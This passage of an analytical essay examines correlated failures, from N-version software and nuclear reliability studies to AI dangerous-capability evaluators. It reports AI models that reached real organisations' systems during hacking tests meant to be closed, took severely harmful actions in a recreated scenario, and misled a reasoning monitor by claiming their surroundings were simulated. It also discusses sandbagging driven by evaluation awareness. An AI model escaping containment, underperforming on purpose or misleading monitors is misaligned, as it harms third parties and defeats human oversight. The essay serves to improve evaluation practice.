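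The critics also called the 200-case acceptance test inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had already tested their programs, and that these programs failed far less often than the ones in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. In one of those experiments, single programs failed on 27% of inputs and groups of three, which decided by vote, failed on 20%, so voting barely helped. However, the inputs may have been unusually difficult.

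The best evidence against the critics is a NASA experiment in which four universities wrote 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's and ran them on 921,000 cases. According to Knight and Leveson, the group that analysed the results included one of the critics, John Kelly, and it too rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The critics may still have been right that a stricter process reduces joint failures, but nobody had run a controlled experiment to test this. All these studies also used small programs written by students.

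Mark Joseph, another of Avizienis's former students, objected that a voting system gives a wrong output only if the failed versions make similar errors, since otherwise they disagree and the system can detect a problem. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no output has also failed, which is true of an aircraft in flight. The objection matters more for evaluators, who can stop and investigate a disagreement. But when the question is whether a model has a capability, two evaluators who both miss it give the same wrong answer, so there is no disagreement to investigate.

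### Why separate teams fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed mathematically that teams working in complete isolation can still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. This happens because some cases are harder than others for every team.

Imagine all the teams that might have written the program, and let t(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on case x. Now pick two teams at random. On any particular case x, knowing that one team failed tells us nothing about the other, so both fail with probability t(x)². To find how often they fail together over all cases, we take the average of t(x)², which is E[t²]. The variance of t is E[t²] − E[t]², and rearranging gives

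P(both fail) = E[t]² + Var(t)

The term E[t]² is the product of the two teams' average failure rates, which would be the probability that both fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Suppose that 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 90% | 10% | 100% |
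| Chance that one team fails | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.059 |
| Chance that both teams fail | 0.0001 | 0.25 | 0.0251 |

The teams fail together about seven times as often as they would if their failures were independent, in which case the joint failure rate would be 0.059², or 0.0035. Learning that one team failed on an unknown case raises the probability that the case is hard from 10% to 85%, and the probability that the other team also failed from 6% to 43%.

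When programs tend to fail on the same cases, a very reliable system can need many more of them. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical examples, a single program fails in two of every 10,000 cases, and no case causes more than 10% of programs to fail. A designer who assumed that failures were independent would expect a vote among five programs to fail less than once in a billion cases, but reaching that rate would actually take 17. Adding programs to the vote can even make a wrong answer more likely, as happens on cases that more than half of all teams get wrong.

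### Teams that use different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Cases that are hard with method A need not be hard with method B, so each method has its own failure probabilities, tA(x) and tB(x). The chance that a team using A and a team using B both fail is

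E[tA] × E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same cases and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. If it is negative, the teams fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose each method still fails half the time on 10% of cases and 1% of the time on the rest, but the cases that are hard for A are easy for B and vice versa. The two teams then both fail on 0.11% of cases, compared with 0.35% if their failures were independent and 2.5% if they used the same method.

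Real methods may not complement each other so neatly. Littlewood and Miller found positive correlations in the data from Knight and Leveson's experiment. Data from another experiment, in which researchers planted errors in programs, gave a negative correlation, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They consider it reasonable to expect some benefit from different methods, but not to claim independence. Also, if method B is much less reliable than method A overall, a team using A and a team using B can fail together more often than two teams that both use A.

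### Shared errors between language models

Language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with writing many versions of the same program, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Other researchers have measured whether different models make the same mistakes, using exam questions with known answers.

The largest of these studies is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took pairs of models and looked at the multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong, to see how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

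| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer about seven percentage points more often if they came from the same company. The increase was about the same for two models with the same basic architecture. Models from different companies can also share errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them.

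More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend with a different measure, which corrects for chance agreement. Wrong official answers might explain some of this trend, because two good models that both give the right answer to such a question will appear to share an error.

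Models may share more wrong answers than random guessing would produce simply because they favour certain answer positions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allows for this by keeping each model's pattern of wrong choices but shuffling it across the questions. It compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All three Claude models shared more wrong answers with GPT-4.1 than the shuffled data did. The excess was statistically significant for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 but not for Opus 4.7, which had only 12 wrong answers in common with GPT-4.1. The models were confident in these shared errors, so a user could not have spotted them by looking for hesitation. However, the sample was small and the analysis was exploratory.

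Two models may seldom err on the same questions, yet choose the same wrong answer whenever they do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), which tested 15 models, more clearly shows joint failures of the kind Knight and Leveson counted. Every model was wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If their errors were independent, even 15 models that were each wrong half the time would all fail on only 0.003% of questions. A majority vote of the 15 was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model at 90.5%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

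Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues had the most accurate model from each company grade other models by comparing their answers with its own. Suppose the grader gets 20 of 100 questions wrong. A weaker model gets 35 wrong, including 15 of those 20, and gives the same wrong answer as the grader on nine of the 15. The grader marks those nine answers correct and marks the weaker model's answers wrong on the five questions that only the weaker model got right, so the weaker model scores 69 instead of 65.

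Kim and colleagues found this inflation for models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the grader's own company. Models more accurate than the grader got scores that were too low because the grader could not recognise correct answers to questions it had got wrong itself. In dangerous-capability evaluations, which sometimes use AI graders, a score that is too low is the more serious error because it can give false reassurance about a new model.

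### What carries over to evaluators

Littlewood applies the same reasoning to hardware in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, so the reasoning is not specific to programmers. For AI evaluators, a case is a dangerous capability that some model has, and t is the chance that a competent evaluator misses it. Some capabilities are surely harder for everyone to detect than others. Almost any hacking test would reveal that a model can solve simple puzzles, but many would miss a skill that appears only after days of work or with specialised tools.

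In the earlier example, each evaluator missed 20% of real capabilities, and half of those misses came from a shared assumption. Now suppose the evaluators share no assumption, but 80% of capabilities are easy to detect and 20% are hard. Each evaluator misses an easy one 5% of the time and a hard one 80% of the time, which still makes 20% overall. Three evaluators then all miss a capability with probability

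0.8 × 0.05³ + 0.2 × 0.8³ = 0.1025

With the same 30% prior as before, if three evaluators find the capability absent, there is a 4.2% chance that the model has it, the same as with the shared assumption. But here adding evaluators helps, and if ten find the capability absent, the chance falls to 0.9%. With the shared assumption, the chance levels off at 4.1%, and it levels off at some value in any beta-factor model.

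Evaluators can also miss the same capability for different reasons, just as unrelated faults made programs fail together. If one uses a weak prompt and another sets too short a time limit, both will miss a capability that is hard to bring out. Two evaluators' errors are therefore not necessarily independent just because they made different choices. By Littlewood and Miller's argument, the most useful second evaluator is one whose method works well where the first one's works badly. For example, an evaluator who runs hundreds of short automated tasks would gain more from a partner who spends weeks on a few long tasks than from one who runs short tasks with different software.

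The students in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately, while the AI institutes in the joint exercises talked throughout. Eckhardt and Lee's formula leaves out mistakes that teams pick up from each other, so evaluators could miss the same capabilities more often than the formula implies. However, if one evaluator tells the others about a better prompt, they will all miss fewer capabilities, though their remaining misses may be more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but can make the programs less diverse.

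The size of the effect does not carry over to dangerous-capability evaluations. Knight and Leveson could show that joint failures were ten times as common as independence predicts because they had a trusted program and a million cases. The language-model researchers had answer keys, but evaluators have nothing comparable to either. Even in software, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare.

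Knight and Leveson describe two earlier experiments that used agreement as the reference value, counting an output as correct whenever both versions of a program produced it. Those experiments could easily have missed any error that the two versions shared.

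## Assumptions that AI evaluators share

AI evaluators can't count the errors they have in common, but they can identify the assumptions most of them share and work out what would follow if one were false. Because a shared assumption could be wrong for all of them at once, some risk remains however many evaluators find a capability absent. It therefore helps to know which way each assumption biases results and whether comparing evaluators would expose the problem.

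### Failure as evidence of inability

Developers increasingly defend a model's release with a safety case, a structured argument that the model's risk is acceptable. Barnett and Thiergart found that these arguments often depend on two assumptions. One is that a model probably can't cause harm with a capability it hasn't shown in tests. The other is that weaker forms of a dangerous capability appear before the dangerous form, which gives evaluators some warning.

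The first premise holds only if evaluators are better than attackers at bringing out what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think this is possible in principle, because evaluators can use versions of a model that have had no safety training and can train it further on dangerous tasks. Evaluators lose this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or someone steals them, and they may never have had it over a well-resourced state. When the premise fails, evaluations give false reassurance. An outside reviewer can sometimes catch the mistake without running any tests. A Frontier Model Forum report on third-party assessments lists treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence among the common flaws that reviewers find in safety arguments.

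Several developers have built their safety frameworks on the second premise, that a weaker form of a dangerous capability appears before the dangerous form. According to Barnett and Thiergart, Anthropic's first framework and Google DeepMind's discussed this premise explicitly, while OpenAI's and a later version of Anthropic's depended on it implicitly. The premise could fail if the gap between the two forms is so small that developers cross it between scheduled tests. Both forms could also arise together from one improvement in training, or a new elicitation method could suddenly bring out both.

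Comparing evaluators' results would not reveal whether the assumption that a weaker skill appears before the dangerous capability is wrong, because evaluators all test the current model and the assumption is about the next one. They could instead test a series of older models and check whether the weaker skill came first. Even if it did for all ten capabilities tested, the 95% upper bound on the rate of exceptions would be 26%.

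### Threats and thresholds taken from developers

Outside evaluators often look for the dangers a developer has named and apply the developer's own thresholds, as METR did when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol against OpenAI's Critical level. The Frontier Model Forum describes one common type of outside review as confirmatory, in which reviewers work within the developer's framework and may rerun its most important tests with the same prompts and scoring.

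In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found large gaps in the frameworks of 12 AI developers. They scored the developers on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best scored 34% and the median was 18%. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, because they concentrated on fixed categories such as hacking and weapons of mass destruction. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. The scores involve judgement and cover only published commitments, so a developer may do more or less in practice. But Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also describe methods of anticipating misuse as immature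 and note that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

If a developer's framework omits a threat, every evaluator who relies on the framework is likely to give false reassurance about it. Comparing their results would not reveal the error, just as comparing ten nuclear plants' analyses could not show how often a pressure sensor sticks if none of them modelled it. Vague thresholds can cause false alarms as well as false reassurance, but a comparison might reveal these errors, because two evaluators with the same data could disagree about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

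Several developers also measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could weaken standards across the industry. For example, if each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the riskiest model on the market, ten successive releases could raise the accepted risk 2.6-fold.

An evaluator who writes a threat model before reading the developer's list can avoid depending on it. The Frontier Model Forum cites METR and Apollo Research, which looks for signs of scheming in AI models, as examples of organisations that bring their own methods. It adds that few people combine skill in elicitation with deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity.

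### Access, information and time

Outside evaluators can test only what the developer lets them test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, which is often all that outside evaluators get, they can send prompts to the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets evaluators train the model on their own data. White-box access adds a full view of the internal workings.

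Not having access to a model's word probabilities limits evaluators most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing it, but an attacker who asks several thousand times will almost certainly see it. With those probabilities, the evaluator could calculate how likely the answer is without having to see it first.

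Evaluators also often have little time. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and AISI had at most a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues explain that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build custom software or repeat failed runs. They rely instead on public benchmarks and shared prompting resources, which makes their methods more alike.

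Limited access mostly causes evaluators to miss capabilities, although Charnock and colleagues note that it can also lead them to overestimate a model, because they can't repeat tests or put the results in context. Comparing results from several outside evaluators would not reveal a limit they all share. Comparing their results with the developer's might, because the developer has full access, but few developers share internal results in enough detail. In one case, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own.

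Developers have reasons to limit access: evaluators could leak trade secrets or carry knowledge from one developer to another, and during a longer test the developer may change the model so much that the results no longer apply to the released version. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks, for example by keeping the model on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. Giving only some evaluators deeper access can be enough to break the dependence, and one evaluator with white-box access may add more than several more who can only send prompts.

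### Tasks and test software

Both US AISI and the international network used the Cybench puzzles, and Anthropic's hacking evaluations began with them in February 2025, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

Broken tasks make scores too low, as on Intercode, but scores can be too high if a model saw the published solutions during training. Evaluators who use the same tasks share either error, and using private tasks avoids this.

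### One contractor, several developers

Even private tasks can be shared if one company writes them for several developers. In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests that should have been closed to the internet. In a statement on 30 July, Anthropic said its partner in the three incidents it had found was Irregular, which later also tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In a later analysis, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and confirmed that Irregular had built all four tests.

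Meta disclosed a breach in August and blamed a misconfiguration by the third-party tester Irregular, according to the Reuters journalists Pardesi, Sultan and Dey. Irregular told them it was the "exact same" fault that Anthropic had disclosed. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also affected. (That breach was separate from the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which began in one of OpenAI's own test environments.) The fourth developer was Google, which confirmed that its Gemini model entered three companies' systems during a test run by Irregular in May, according to a press report quoted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about such incidents.

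The companies' accounts differ on how far the fault extended. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces it to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different one. If Anthropic is right, the fault was probably in something that several tasks shared, such as the network settings. Anthropic's account seems more likely, since it describes three separate scenarios and Irregular mainly discusses one. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that Irregular would not say whether the fault had affected other clients.

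The fault probably had little effect on average scores. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, and Irregular puts the rate below one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. The incidents are evidence of a common-cause failure in containing the models, but not of errors in the capability results.

The incidents also show that a shared fault can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic discovered the problem at least six months after its earliest incident, although several developers were using Irregular's tests. Comparing their scores would have helped little, because so few runs were affected. Anthropic found the incidents by searching old transcripts after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but that search missed the transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

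Anthropic describes its outside partners as providing independent assessments. One of them, Irregular, is a separate company, but its assessments of different developers' models are not independent of one another. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*, Irregular has about 45 employees and sometimes gives models an impossible task and scores the techniques they try. Its staff's view of what counts as a good technique can therefore influence the results for every client. Irregular says it usually has to deliver results within 48 to 72 hours.

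Fixing the fault may have introduced a new shared bias. Semafor reported that Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new way to contain them. Irregular argues that tests without internet access can be less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. The restriction is sensible, but it could make every client's model look less capable than it would be when used by a real attacker. Evaluators with their own test environments may face the same problem. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a separate incident in which AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and tightened its controls on that access before resuming.

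### Limits on elicitation

Evaluators can also agree on a score that is too low because none of them has found a good way to use the model. Barnett and Thiergart describe how GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws in the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark. The Naptime project then gave the same model a better harness, and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. Evaluators who all used the original harness would probably have agreed on a figure near 5%.

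Evaluators who try different prompts and tools can expose part of this error, as the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses did. But before a release, all evaluators can use only the methods known at the time, while attackers can keep improving theirs for as long as the model is available. Evaluators could estimate the size of the error by retesting old models with new methods. If a model that first solved 20% of tasks solves 35% a year later, evaluators have reason to expect the newest models' scores to rise too, though perhaps by a different amount.

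### Graders built on similar models

Evaluators increasingly use AI models to grade transcripts because there are too many for people to read. After Anthropic found the fourth incident, it searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search flagged. The review found the four known incidents and no others as severe. This result is reassuring, but Claude was reviewing other Claude models' work, and similar models tend to share errors.

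Anthropic also checked whether its monitoring software would have caught the first three incidents. One set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have missed one of the incidents because it treated the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated as true. Several evaluators could be misled in the same way if their graders read the same reasoning.

AI graders tend to err towards false reassurance, because they may be too lenient about a model's behaviour or too weak to recognise its correct answers. Evaluators can avoid this problem by using tasks that need no judgement to grade, such as recovering a password. For other tasks, they can use graders from different developers or have people grade a sample. But a sample only reveals common errors. If people found no incidents in 300 transcripts that the AI grader had cleared, up to 1% of all cleared transcripts could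 still contain one, or as many as 92,000 in 9.2 million.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

Every evaluator has to assume that a model's behaviour in tests is a guide to its behaviour in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, undermines this assumption because the model could deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous skill or behave better than it would elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues mention that Apollo Research found Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception in tests hard to interpret for this reason. Training a model on the tested skill may prevent deliberate underperformance, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only for skills that people can demonstrate, which excludes any beyond human ability.

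Anthropic's pre-release audits did not show that its models might behave as badly as they did in the four incidents. Anthropic now says that designing tests that represent how a model behaves in use is an open research problem. When it recreated one incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% could overstate how often they would do the same on a real system.

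Evaluators can't establish what a model believed just by reading its reasoning. In July Anthropic wrote that its models had believed the real systems were part of a simulation, but it later said it should not have made such strong claims from what the models had written. It then reran parts of the transcripts with altered evidence, examined the models' internal workings, and concluded that their reasoning had been biased towards continuing the task.

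Comparing evaluators' results can't reveal much about this assumption if a model can recognise all of their tests. Evidence from real use after release doesn't depend on the assumption, and white-box access sometimes provides evidence that can't be found in the model's output.

### How the assumptions compare

| Assumption | Likely error | Would comparing evaluators reveal it? | What would break the dependence |
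|---|---|---|---|
| A capability not shown in tests is absent | False reassurance | Only if one evaluator gets more out of the model | Evaluators with better access and methods than attackers |
| Weaker forms appear first | False reassurance about the next model | No | Tests on a series of older models; more frequent tests |
| The developer has listed the important threats | False reassurance | No, if all use the list | A threat model written before reading the developer's |
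| The developer's thresholds are right | Either direction | Partly, if evaluators interpret them differently | Measurable thresholds set by someone else |
| The access and time granted are enough | Mostly false reassurance | Only by comparison with the developer's results | White-box access or more time for at least one evaluator |
| Common tasks and software work as intended | Either direction | No | Private tasks; separately built test environments |
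| Elicitation is good enough | False reassurance | Partly, if methods differ | New methods tried on old models |
| AI graders are accurate | Mostly false reassurance | No, if the graders are similar | Checkable outcomes; different graders; human samples |
| Models behave in tests as in use | Often false reassurance | Hardly | Evidence from real use; white-box methods |

### Common methods or deliberate diversity

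The Frontier Model Forum supports shared methods because AI has no technical standards for capability evaluations, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. An assessor who reruns a developer's test with the same prompts and scoring can find errors in the original. The Forum also thinks confidence should rise when several parties reach similar conclusions by different methods.

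The Irregular case partly supports both views. One fault affected several developers, but once Anthropic found it, Irregular could fix it for all of its clients. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that Meta learned of its own incident from Irregular. If each developer had used a different test environment, each would have had to find its own faults.

Suppose four developers each need a test environment, and any environment has a 10% chance of containing a serious hidden fault. If they share one, they can pool their money to check it, which might reduce that chance to 3%.

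| | One shared environment | One shared and better checked | Four separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault in each environment | 10% | 3% | 10% |
| Average number of developers affected | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 10% | 3% | 34% |
| Chance that all four are affected | 10% | 3% | 0.01% |

The shared, better-checked environment is the best choice if the fault lets models escape, because each affected developer can cause harm. If the fault hides a dangerous capability, separate environments are better, because the greater concern is that every test misses it and nobody has a reason to look again. Their advantage would be smaller in practice than in the table, since separate teams tend to make some of the same mistakes.

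Evaluators should therefore probably share definitions, reporting formats and containment standards, which has few drawbacks, and a small set of tasks, which would help them find errors in their software. They should keep their main tasks, elicitation methods and graders different, because sharing these would remove disagreements that could reveal a mistake, as shared failure rates can in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Keeping them different would cost more, and it would be hard for a firm that has three days to deliver its results.

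### What the rules require

Existing rules cover evaluators' access in more detail than their dependence on one another. The EU's Code of Practice calls for signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues complain that the Code doesn't explain what this means in practice, and propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, requires enough technical access to assess the characteristic in question. Better access helps evaluators question the developer's claims, but it doesn't stop two evaluators from using the same contractor or benchmark.

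The law may reinforce evaluators' reliance on developers' thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks, and a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It would be harder to catch a developer breaking its thresholds if they were vague.

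Developers largely choose for themselves whether to use independent evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum lists independent judgement as a feature of good third-party assessment, but it describes its members' practices and does not set standards. It also accepts that a developer's own staff can do some open-ended assessments if they are separate enough from the team responsible. Seven of the 12 developers that Stelling and colleagues examined did not commit to involving internal auditors.

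Anthropic's agreement with METR to investigate the four incidents goes further than most. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. This access makes it harder for Anthropic to steer the findings by choosing what METR sees. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic and METR can extend it.

Most of the changes since the incidents concern containment. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet certain conditions before they test unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that ends a test and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gains internet access. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties.

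Disclosure could also help people judge how independent several assessments are. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of AI tests, argues that evaluators should be able to tell a client months later whether its tests ran on a faulty configuration. If evaluators also published which contractor, tasks, harness and graders they used, readers could see when several findings that a model lacks a dangerous capability depended on the same ones.

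## Checks against simulators, controlled trials and questions with known answers

*Lessons Learned on Benchmarking from the International Human Reliability Analysis Empirical Study* describes how researchers in the nuclear industry compared methods with data as well as with one another. Real accidents are too rare to provide enough data, so analysts stage a harmless event that resembles the real one, or ask questions whose answers they already know, and score predictions against the outcome or the known answers. How useful the scores are depends on how closely these substitutes resemble the real event.

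### Predicting the mistakes of reactor operators

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of probabilistic risk assessment that estimates how likely people are to make mistakes, such as failing to close a leaking pipe. At the Halden Reactor Project in Norway in 2006, 14 crews of licensed operators worked through accidents in a simulator of a complete nuclear plant. For the International HRA Empirical Study, 13 teams from industry, regulators and research institutes estimated how likely the crews were to fail at 13 actions, without seeing the crews' results.

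The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission supported the study and published its final report, *The International HRA Empirical Study*, which explains how the organisers kept the comparison blind. The crews didn't know which accidents to expect. The staff who analysed the crews' performance hadn't seen the predictions, and the group that reviewed the predictions hadn't seen the crews' results. All the teams had the same information, including the plant's procedures, and when one team asked a question, the organisers sent the answer to all of them. The teams had to predict what would make each action hard or easy and what the crews would do, as well as give a probability for each action.

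There were two accidents, each in a basic and a complex version. In the first, a tube broke in one of the three steam generators, where water from the reactor gives up its heat. The crew had to find and isolate the damaged generator, then cool the reactor and lower its pressure. In the complex version, a steam line broke at the same time, and the radiation readings that normally reveal a broken tube were missing.

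In the second accident, the steam generators lose their water supply. If the crew can't restore it, they have to start emergency cooling once two of the three generators are less than 12% full. In the complex version, two of the three gauges kept reading above 12% while the generators ran dry.

*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* gives the number of crews that failed at each action:

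| Action | Version | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Broken tube** | | |
| Close off a leaking valve within five minutes, when the display shows it as closed | Complex | 7 of 7 |
| The same, when the display shows it as open | Complex | 0 of 7 |
| Find and isolate the damaged generator | Complex | 7 of 14 |
| The same | Basic | 1 of 14 |
| Lower the pressure | Complex | 2 of 14 |
| The same | Basic | 1 of 14 |
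| Cool the reactor | Complex | 0 of 14 |
| The same | Basic | 1 of 14 |
| Stop the emergency water injection | Basic | 0 of 14 |
| **Loss of water supply** | | |
| Start emergency cooling before the generators run dry | Complex | 7 of 10 |
| The same | Basic | 0 of 10 |
| Start it within 25 minutes of their running dry | Complex | 0 of 7 |
| The same | Basic | No data |

Only ten crews had usable results for the second accident because of simulator problems. The last row has no data because every crew in the basic version met the first deadline.

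### Where the predictions went wrong

The NRC calculated a 90% range for the true failure probability of each action. When none of 14 crews fails, that range runs from about 0.0001 to 0.13, which includes almost any prediction an analyst might make for an easy action. Nearly all the teams' predictions for the easier actions in the first accident fell within these ranges, but this is weak evidence that the predictions were right.

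The results for the hardest actions are much more informative. Seven of ten crews failed at the action with the misleading gauges, so the upper end of the range is only about twice the lower end. Many teams predicted too low a chance of failure for this action and for the two hardest actions in the first accident. Suppose a team predicted a 0.1 chance of failure for the action with the misleading gauges. If that were right, seven or more of ten crews would fail in about one in 110,000 such experiments.

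Forester, Dang and colleagues, in *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, trace part of this optimism to the assumption that a crew needs to do little thinking once it has opened the right written procedure. Several methods let analysts leave out the chance of a wrong diagnosis after that point, which in one method makes the starting probability of failure ten times lower. But in the simulator, crews had to keep interpreting readings while they followed the steps. Other teams of analysts described the difficulties in writing but did not reflect them in their numbers. Some gave easy and very hard actions failure probabilities within a factor of two or three of each other.

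Comparing the teams' estimates with each other would not have exposed this optimism. Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each action, the estimates for the first accident differed by a factor of roughly 30 to 100. The organisers could have concluded from this spread that the methods were unreliable, but not that the teams as a group were too optimistic about the hardest actions.

Most teams also wrongly assumed that a crew that missed the first deadline for emergency cooling would be more likely to miss the second, which made their predictions too high. Many calculated this with the same widely used model. All seven crews that missed the first deadline met the second, because they had more time and clearer signs that the gauges were wrong. The teams' estimates for the second accident differed less than those for the first, by a factor of about ten, and *Assessment of HRA Method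 Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* suggests the common model as one possible reason. If so, the teams agreed more closely partly because they shared a false assumption.

The teams did better at ranking than at estimating probabilities, as in the ASSURANCE exercise. Their predictions, taken together, put the four hardest actions of the first accident in the right order. They didn't clearly separate the other five, but the crews' results didn't separate all of those either. Individual teams often got the order wrong. No method's estimates were consistently too high or too low across the actions. The NRC points out that this matters to regulators, who often assume that certain simple methods err on the side of caution.

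A prediction can also be right for the wrong reasons. One team's probabilities for the first accident mostly fell within the measured ranges, although the team had trouble identifying what made the actions difficult. Its method relies mainly on how much time the crew has, which may have been enough to predict these results but might not be for other actions. Similarly, three crews started emergency cooling in time despite the misleading gauges, but only one had worked out that the gauges were wrong. The other two acted because the reactor's pressure was high, which they had unintentionally caused.

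### Feedback and a second study

After the first accident, the organisers showed the teams how the crews had done. The estimates of one team, which used a method called ATHEANA, had mostly matched the results poorly. The team noticed that the crews moved through the procedures faster, and varied more, than it would have expected of American crews, and it adjusted its estimates for the second accident. Forester and colleagues report that these matched the results very closely.

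This suggests that evaluators can use stand-in data to correct estimates as well as to score them, but the evidence comes from one team and three measured actions. The NRC found that some other teams did worse on the second accident than on the first. The ATHEANA team had also learned about these particular crews, which might not help it predict how operators at another plant would behave.

Another weakness of the first study was that all but one of the methods were used by a single team, so the organisers could seldom tell whether an error came from the method or the team. To address such limitations, the NRC supported a follow-up in an American plant's simulator, with two or three teams using each method. At most four crews attempted each action. All four failed the hardest action and three failed the next hardest, and the teams' predicted failure probabilities for both were again generally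 too low. For the easiest action, which no crew failed, the predictions differed by a factor of about 1,000. The same optimism appeared with different crews and a different plant, so it is less likely to be a quirk of the Halden experiment.

### How the simulator differs from a real accident

Some features of the Halden experiment made failure more likely than it would be at a real plant. Each crew was one operator short, so a colleague had to cover the missing operator's duties. The organisers set stricter deadlines than most risk analyses use, and many crews that missed one completed the action soon afterwards. They also made the complex accidents harder than those in a typical PRA. But operators in a simulator know that nobody will die from a mistake, and they probably expect something to go wrong. The failure rates therefore can't go straight into a plant's PRA, and are more useful for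 finding causes of failure that a method overlooks.

The number of crews also limits the data, which, according to the NRC, provide little evidence about probabilities much below 0.05 to 0.1. Showing that an action fails less than once in 1,000 attempts would take about 3,000 runs without a failure, by the same arithmetic as for years without an accident. Each of the 14 crews would have to complete more than 200 runs, so they would no longer be facing the accident for the first time.

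### Ammonia clouds in field trials

In ASSURANCE, nobody could check the teams' estimates of how far a cloud of ammonia would remain deadly. Gant, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Pressure-Liquefied Ammonia Jet Dispersion*, tested similar calculations against measurements. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers had released ammonia outdoors in two series of trials, Desert Tortoise and FLADIS, and recorded its concentration with arcs of sensors downwind. Teams from North America and Europe, 21 in all, tried to reproduce the measurements between 2021 and 2024. They submitted 27 sets of results, using models that ranged from simple charts to detailed simulations of air flow.

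The comparison used two measures of error, among others. Let R be the measured concentration divided by the predicted one. Then

geometric mean bias = exp(average of ln R)

geometric variance = exp(average of (ln R)²)

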